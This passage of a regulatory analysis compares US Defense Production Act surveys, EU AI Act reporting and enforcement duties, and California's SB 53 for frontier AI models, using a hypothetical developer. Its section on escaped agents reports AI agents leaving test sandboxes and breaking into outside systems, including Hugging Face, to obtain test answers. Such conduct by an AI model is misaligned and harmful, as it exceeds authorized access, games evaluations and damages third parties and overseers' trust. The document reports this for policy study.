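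Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but the latest renewals have been much shorter than those of 2014 and 2019, which lasted five and six years. When the 2019 renewal expired on 30 September 2025, Congress let the Act lapse until November. It then extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it again to 30 September 2026.

This year Congress acted before the deadline. The Senate passed the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Trump signed it the next day. Section 2004 of the law moved the DPA's expiry date to 11 December 2026.

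The survey power was therefore still in force at the beginning of December 2026, but was due to expire within days. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were then discussing another stopgap budget, lasting into late March, but had not agreed on one. Congress could use a stopgap bill to extend the DPA, as it did in September, but the bill would have to do so expressly.

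Even a short lapse could disrupt AI reporting. Suppose BIS sends the developer in the test case a questionnaire on 1 December and gives it 30 days to answer. If the Act expires on 11 December, the authority for the questionnaire ends 20 days before the answers are due. A general federal law preserves penalties incurred before a temporary statute expires, but this developer would not yet have missed its deadline, so it could reasonably argue that it had broken no law. BIS could ask again once Congress revived the Act, but the developer would have gained some time.

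The 2025 lapse covered 15 October, one of the four reporting dates BIS had proposed. If the rule had been in force, the government would have had no power to demand that quarter's notices on the day they were due. The previous lapse was longer. It ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and included the Gulf War.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would replace these short extensions with one lasting until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026. As of 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Representative Davidson of Ohio also offered the bill's text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

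The bill would not change the basic power in section 705. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000, and the maximum fine for breaching confidentiality by the same amount. Even a $100,000 fine is less than half an hour's revenue for the developer in the test case.

The bill would also stop the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. BIS could still ask how long research projects took with and without a model. If it asked for individual researchers' records, it would probably have to let the company remove the names, since a log of how fast each person works could easily embarrass someone.

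Two other changes in the bill could affect section 705 indirectly. Limiting Title I to declared emergencies would make it harder to justify collecting information for Title I's purposes in normal times. But the bill would also create a subcommittee that must study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense. If Congress wrote that task into the Act, BIS could argue that collecting information about AI models helped to administer the Act.

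### How an administration could restart AI reporting

BIS still surveys industries. On 16 November 2026, the Department of War and BIS announced a survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, Newsroom America reported from a government release. The agencies want to know how the cost and time of getting parts approved hold the technology back. The survey covers about 500 manufacturing entities, far more than an AI survey would need to cover. Newsroom America's report omits the survey's legal basis and whether companies must answer, but BIS usually relies on section 705 for its industrial base surveys.

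A Commerce secretary who wanted to run a survey would not need a new executive order, because the 2012 delegation still applies. BIS would define the survey's scope and purpose, check what other agencies already had, clear the questions with the White House budget office, and send them out. In practice, the secretary would want the President's support. Biden's Commerce Department took 88 days to get from the executive order to the first survey, and BIS now has an earlier questionnaire to work from.

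Permanent reporting would take longer. A new President would probably begin with another executive order, and BIS would then publish a new proposal. The DPA requires at least 30 days for public comments on a regulation, and BIS would have to respond to them in writing, though it can issue a temporary rule first in urgent circumstances. Reusing the 2024 proposal would save some drafting, but BIS wrote it when almost no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations. The Biden administration did not finish its rule in the nearly 15 months between its executive order and the order's revocation.

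Funding limits could cause further delay. Section 104 of the September budget law generally bars agencies from using the law's funds to start or resume activities that had no funding in the previous year. BIS could probably run one more survey with its existing staff, but a new AI reporting office might have to wait for a full-year budget.

Besides being faster, a single survey would let BIS ask about the unreleased model in the test case without waiting for a new training run. But it would cover only one moment. If BIS sent it a month before the researchers started using the model, the developer could truthfully report no change in how fast they worked. BIS could repeat the survey every few months, defining the purpose again each time, but a court might eventually decide that this was a permanent reporting system set up without the public comments that a regulation requires.

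## What the EU AI Act makes developers document and report

The EU AI Act's reporting duties are permanent and apply without an agency having to send out a survey or a legislature having to renew the law. They fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU.

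The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of earlier models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, adopted that July, did not delay this.

### When the Act presumes systemic risk

The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because outsiders can seldom judge that, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

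Under Recital 111, the cumulative total includes computation used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they cannot override the text. A model that used 8 × 10^24 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^24 in later stages is therefore over the 10^25 threshold. In the United States, BIS's proposed rule had left open whether computation from these stages should be added together.

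In the test case, the original version of the new model exceeds the EU threshold by a factor of 30, and the more efficient variant by a factor of 7.5.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power could apply to a small but very capable model, though the Commission would first have to find out about it.

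### Two weeks to notify

Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more because developers reserve chips long before a large run. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold.

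Suppose the developer in the test case settles its compute budget on 1 March for a run starting on 1 June, and intends to sell the model in Europe. Its notice is due by 15 March, eleven weeks before training starts. Under BIS's quarterly system, the developer would have reported the same plan to the US government in mid-April.

But the European notice contains much less than BIS wanted. The Commission asks the developer in particular to estimate the compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate. It does not ask at this stage for test results, security measures or planned uses. The developer in the test case could satisfy most of the requirement by writing "3.0 × 10^26 FLOP" and showing the multiplication.

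The developer can attach arguments that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the developer, which can meet it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer can't rely on safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. Its duties continue until the Commission informs it that the arguments have been accepted. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change or turn out to have been misleading.

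A developer that contests its classification has a reason to reveal far more than the basic notice requires, because the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training techniques and actual or predicted benchmark results. A developer that accepts the classification does not have to disclose any of this yet. In the test case, contesting would probably fail, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and a model that halves the time its developer's research takes is unlikely to be mediocre.

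### What developers keep on file and what they send

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation covering the training and testing process and the results of its evaluation. Annex XI sets the minimum contents:

- the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters;
- how the developer trained it, and on what data;
- the compute, training time and energy used;
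- for models with systemic risk, the evaluation results and their limitations, any adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

The developer writes and keeps this file. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf. The developer must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build its model into their own products. Developers of open-source models can avoid some of this paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

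Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The first duty makes testing mandatory, which Executive Order 14110 did not do.

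Article 55 requires the developer to send the Commission only incident reports automatically, not its test results. The developer must report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

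| Duty | Goes to the Commission automatically | Goes to it on request | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Compute estimate and method | Further details | The model's entry on a list of models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Nothing | The whole file | Nothing |
| Training content (Article 53) | Nothing separate | Supporting details | A summary of the content used for training |
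| Evaluation and risk assessment (Article 55) | Nothing | Test records and risk assessments | Nothing |
| Serious incidents (Article 55) | A report on each incident | Further records | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Nothing | Records of the protections | Nothing |

A reader of the public documents could learn that the model exists, that the Commission considers it one of the most advanced, and roughly what text and images it was trained on. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the rest, including trade secrets.

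### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act specifies little about how thorough a risk assessment must be. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, commits signatories to sending the AI Office much of the information that the Act lets developers keep on file until asked.

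The first is a Framework, which sets out how the company will identify, measure and reduce systemic risks across all its models. It must state what level of risk the company would find unacceptable and who is responsible for deciding. The company must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

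The second is the Safety and Security Model Report, which covers a single model. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests and their results, the remaining risks, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

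The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting an incident without "undue delay". The company has two days to make its first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. In the test case, a break-in by the new model to an outside computer system might cause none of the harms in the Act's definition but could still count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code.

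The public learns less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive passages.

The Code goes further than BIS's 2024 proposal in addressing models that speed up research. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider. The four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Automated research is not one of them, so a company would consider it mainly for what it might lead to, such as a loss of control.

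Two passages on the contents of the Model Report come closer to the test case. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026), quotes both. Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires a "high-level description" of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

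A developer reporting honestly on the new model would therefore disclose that its researchers had been using it. It might not disclose that their projects now took half the time, since neither passage requires a measurement. The report would also arrive late. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR, an organization that tests AI models, which found that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026. The report may never come due if the developer never releases the model.

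### Who signed, and what signing changes

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains nearly everything relevant to dangerous capabilities. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. No leading Chinese developer had joined. In its FAQ on the enforcement powers that began in August 2026, the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

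Articles 52 to 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code, so Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it. Under Article 55, a signatory can rely on the Code to prove that it complies until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company that did not sign could comply without sending the AI Office a Model Report, provided it had done equivalent work and could show this when asked.

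The Code gives its signatories only partial protection. Signing makes it easier for a company to respond to an investigation, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But under Article 55, only compliance with a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a company has met its duties.

For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith.

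### Whether a model kept for internal use is covered

Everything so far assumes that the company places its model on the EU market. The developer in the test case has not released its new model, and the Act does not state whether these duties apply to a model that is only used internally.

The narrow reading starts from Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The Act distinguishes a model, the trained network, from an AI system, the product built around it with an interface, tools and permissions. A company comes under the Act by placing either one on the EU market. A company also comes under the Act by "putting into service" a system, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. Article 2 does not mention putting into service for general-purpose models. If the legislators left it out deliberately, a company can use its own model indefinitely without becoming the provider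 of that model.

The definitions in Article 3 support the same reading. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available on the Union market, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity". People do not usually say that a company supplies something to its own staff. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product law, describes making a product available as an offer or agreement between two or more persons. Article 3 also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, treats the Act, with little qualification, as regulating only models placed on the EU market.

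Pistillo examines two ways around this. The simpler one is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act allows supply free of charge, the Blue Guide equates commercial activity with a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation expressly includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this basis, giving a model to one's own employees could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo has doubts, because this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and the legislators presumably used two terms for a reason.

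He finds the other route more persuasive. It has three steps:

1. Researchers rarely use a bare model. The company connects it to an interface, code, data and computing power, and together these make up an AI system.
2. When the company gives this system to its staff in the EU, it supplies the system for its own use in the Union, which is putting it into service.
3. Recital 97 states that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

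Under recital 97, however, the duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the rights of individuals are not affected. A tool that helps staff write research code seems to fit this exception well.

But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, combines the two sentences into an internal-process exception with three conditions, the third being that the model is not one with systemic risk. Both versions of the test case's model would fail that condition.

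The Commission's 2025 guidelines were less clear. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces their examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve a sale or release, such as offering access through a chatbot or an API (a connection that lets customers' software use the model). The last example confirms that some internal use also counts. It is a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the Union. No example covers a model with systemic risk whose internal use meets neither condition, the case where the 2024 answer mattered.

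A developer might still fall under the "essential" condition if its engineers come to depend on the new model to maintain the older one it sells in Europe, because the new model would then arguably be essential to that service. In the test case, the researchers finished their projects without the new model until recently, which suggests that they find it very useful but could manage without it.

The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much weight a court gives to a recital. A developer would object that recital 97 cannot add a trigger to Article 2 that the legislators omitted, and EU case law does prevent a recital from contradicting an article. The Commission could reply that it is using the recital to explain what "placing on the market" means, which the case law allows. It could also point to Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its release.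 Pistillo adds the practical argument that, under the narrow reading, the Act would cover a company's weaker, specialized internal systems but not its most powerful general models.

The broad reading is better for models with systemic risk because it gives effect to the word "always", but it is far from certain. The guidelines do not bind developers, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and Pistillo, who makes the fullest case for covering internal models, still calls it open.

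Even the broad reading requires some use in the EU. If every researcher with access to the new model works in California, the developer has not put the system into service in the EU, and the third step does not apply. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as when a Californian team sends research results to colleagues in Paris. But that provision concerns systems, and the Act imposes few system-level duties for an AI research assistant because it falls outside the main high-risk categories. The Commission would learn about the assistant's capabilities through duties that apply to the model.

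### The exclusions for research and military use

Even if a developer's model counts as placed on the market, the developer could still invoke two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion at first appears to cover the new model, because the model helps researchers.

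Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and keeps other systems used for research under the Act. To distinguish the two kinds of research, he turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates them by scale and purpose. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops or scales up something for production. The AI equivalent of scientific research might be a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception. Training a $210 million model and using it to build a commercial successor is very different in both scale and purpose.

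The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, and the EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. The wording of Article 2(6), which mentions AI systems "or" models, may also leave a loophole. A developer could build a special-purpose research tool around a general model and argue that the tool's exclusion also covers the model inside it. In the test case, the purpose of the research is probably decisive, because the developer's researchers use the model to make better products and would struggle to show that science was the model's sole purpose.

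Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity "regarding" a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on a model, such as training it or testing it in a laboratory, but not work done with it, such as assigning it to real research projects, because by then the company has put it into service. A developer could answer that its staff were trying out the model before release, but that would be harder to believe after a year, once half the company relied on it, than in the first few weeks.

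The military exclusion in Article 2(3) is less likely to help the developer. It covers AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization operates them. If the developer built a version of the new model into a system solely for a defence ministry, that system could qualify. The developer's own commercial research would not, and using the same model for both would fail the requirement of exclusive use.

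### When the duties begin

For a model that the developer does intend to release, the main duties begin well before release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, the main training on a huge body of data, and to include everything the developer later does to improve the model. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout, including the months when only its own staff can use the model. The Code likewise commits signatories to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

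The rules are less clear when the developer has no plans to release the model, or has not decided. In one FAQ, the European Commission says that companies must notify it about models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". In another, it says they must do so when they know they are "developing one of the most advanced models", without mentioning release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but gave no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

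For the test case, the possibilities look like this:

| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans to release the model in the EU | Notice before training and continuous risk assessment | The same |
| No release planned; some of its researchers use the model in the EU | No duties for the new model | Notice, documentation, evaluation and incident reports |
| No release planned; all use is outside the EU | No duties for the new model | Probably none |

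The more efficient variant is also above 10^25 FLOP, so the result is the same in every row. The result depends on the developer's intention and where its staff are located, which the Commission cannot easily observe and the developer can change. For example, the developer could avoid the result in the second row by cutting off its Paris office's access to the model, though this would inconvenience the staff there.

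The AI Office could learn about the new model indirectly, through the older model that the developer already sells in Europe. If the older model is above the threshold and the developer has signed the Code, the developer's Model Report for that model must outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. If the researchers use the new model for that work, the AI Office would at least learn that they had such a tool. But if they use it only to design a successor, the report on the older model need not mention it, because the successor will start with its own pre-training run and count as a different model.

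## The European Commission's powers to demand information and test models

Under the AI Act's reporting duties, developers write all the documents themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to ask its own questions, test a model, order changes and impose fines.

The European Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and has held with developers since 2025. It may use its formal powers where the talks are not sufficient.

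### Requests for information

A formal inquiry starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may demand the documents a provider must keep and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but does not have to.

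The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

The main limit on the Commission is that it must connect each question to a duty in the Act, whereas BIS could have asked American developers about almost anything relevant to the defense industry. For a question about the halved project times in the test case, the obvious choice is the duty to assess systemic risks, because the Code of Practice lists automated AI research as a possible source of them.

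The Act's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to a European Commission page. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it gives good reasons and access to the information is necessary and proportionate for its work. Under Article 90, it can also issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact at the developer. After informing the board of member-state representatives, the Commission may, but need not, use its powers to investigate.

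### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the same board. It may do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the answers to its requests were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Commission may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. With an API, testers can give the model tasks and see what it does, which is enough for many tests of hacking or biology. With the weights, they could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and test what it can do without them. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules mentioned access to weights and to the computers that host the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August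 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that they cover the technical means of access and the selection of experts.

Even full access to the model in the test case would not directly show that it halves the time its developer's research takes. Like BIS, the AI Office would need either the developer's project records, if they exist, or months to run its own comparison. Article 92 does not require the developer to stop using the model during the tests.

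### Orders and fines

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representative that a foreign provider must appoint in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
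- restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects one of those duties, but cannot use the first item to order it to comply. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, or justify restricting the model's sale. During a structured dialogue, a developer can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

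Market restrictions are the most severe of these measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Such restrictions would not affect the unreleased model in the test case, because the developer has nothing on the market to withdraw. The Commission could perhaps order limits on internal use to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation.

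Article 101 sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. The developer in the test case has a turnover of $2 billion, so its maximum fine is 0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million. That is about 11 days' revenue and less than a third of what the new model cost to train. It is also 6,000 times the largest fine for refusing to answer a Defense Production Act survey. A laboratory that sells nothing would face a maximum of €15 million, however much it spent on research.

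The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request properly, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when setting the fine, so the fine for a first refusal would probably be far less than $60 million.

Article 101 authorizes only fines, although it mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it lists the factors for setting an amount. A developer that refuses access therefore does not automatically owe more each day, but the Commission could impose a larger fine for a long refusal or send a new request.

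The Commission has stronger powers over some AI systems than over models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the inspections and periodic penalties that the Digital Omnibus introduced for some systems, including those built on a company's own model. During these inspections, officials can visit the provider's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In the test case, the researchers' tool might count as such a system if the developer supplied it to staff in the EU. But the inspectors would need to suspect a breach of the rules for systems, and few of those rules apply to a research assistant.

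### Confidentiality and appeals

Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

Developers also have procedural rights. Article 94, which borrows from the EU's rules on product inspections, requires the Commission to give reasons for a measure and normally to let the company respond before adopting it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

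### The letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which Euractiv published on 26 August.

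One set went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and covered their safety and security duties. The Commission asked:

- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

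More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman said the companies that received requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a false reply. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so the provider must supply the information. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request to a company that ignored the first, and the company would only then risk a fine for not answering. A developer could therefore gain some time by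 waiting for the second letter, though this could harm its relations with the AI Office.

### The questions about escaped agents

The letters followed several accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the test's answers. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

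cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but the topics it listed (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August letters. The Commission may therefore have been naming the recipients of those letters rather than announcing a new inquiry.

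After the companies answered, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, this time specifically about the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

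Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission was questioning the companies again because it still lacked an overall picture of the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine for incomplete answers does little to solve that last problem, because a company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic found its three cases only by searching its own records, and the Commission would have struggled to do that search itself.

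Eleven weeks after sending the letters, the AI Office was still analyzing the first answers. Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible later step. The Commission had used its power to ask questions, but had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no finding of a breach and no fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also have argued that the Act did not apply to these tests. It generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. A court might reject this reading, which would also make the Commission's authority depend on an accident. The Commission could step in if the new model in the test case broke into a European company's computers,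 but not if the model doubled the speed of research without any such incident.

### Finding a model that nobody notified

These powers add to self-reporting by letting the Commission choose the questions and compare the answers with its own tests. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the Commission now needs the capacity to do this. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, including those about compute and test results.

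The Commission has to know that a model exists before it can test it. The AI Act has no equivalent of BIS's proposal to make owners of large computing clusters report them, so the AI Office would not automatically learn of an unexplained block of computing power. The Office can learn of a model in several other ways, some of which work only for models that are already public. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the first three reporting tools listed in this table.

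| Source | Who can use it | What the AI Office might learn about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | Staff, contractors and others who work with a provider; they can stay anonymous | That it exists, who uses it and how much faster they work |
| Downstream complaints channel | Companies that build products on a provider's model | Very little, because they see only what the developer sells |
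| General complaints tool | Anyone who gives their name and contact details | Nothing, because it does not accept complaints about duties for general-purpose models |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel's 60 experts | Whatever they can infer from public evidence and their contacts |

The whistleblower tool is the most promising of these for the test case. Its secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An engineer in California could use it too, though EU law could do little to protect her job if the company identified her.

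The Commission could also ask the developer directly. Because the developer already sells a model in the EU, it is a provider, and Article 91 covers information needed to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation". The AI Office could ask every provider to list its models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and state whether it plans to release them. This would avoid Kwon and Casper's circularity problem. The developer might reply that Article 91 covers only the model it sells, or that a model kept for internal use falls outside the Act. But a false list could lead to a fine, and a refusal to answer would itself be informative. This would not work for a developer that sells no model in the EU, because it is not a provider.

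### Staff and leverage

The AI Office depends on outside help for some of its technical work. It has the scientific panel and, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. Outside experts could run a standard set of hacking tests for the Office. Thoroughly evaluating an unfamiliar frontier model is much harder, and the Office would probably need the developer's engineers to explain how the model works and which tools the company's staff use with it.

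The Commission's main leverage over foreign developers is access to the European market. If the developer in the test case earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it $500 million, more than eight times its maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam likewise told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. However, Article 93 refers to restricting "the model", so the Commission might struggle to justify withdrawing the older model on the grounds that the developer had hidden the new one. A developer with no sales or assets in Europe would have little to lose, and the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from it.

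Europe also needs these companies' models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, reports that in July the EU's cybersecurity plans relied on negotiated access to American models. In June, Anthropic had cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If the US government applied a similar order to the new model in the test case, the developer might have to choose between breaking American law and refusing the Commission access.

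## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly covers internal use, so a developer must give the state some information about its best model even if the model is never released. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

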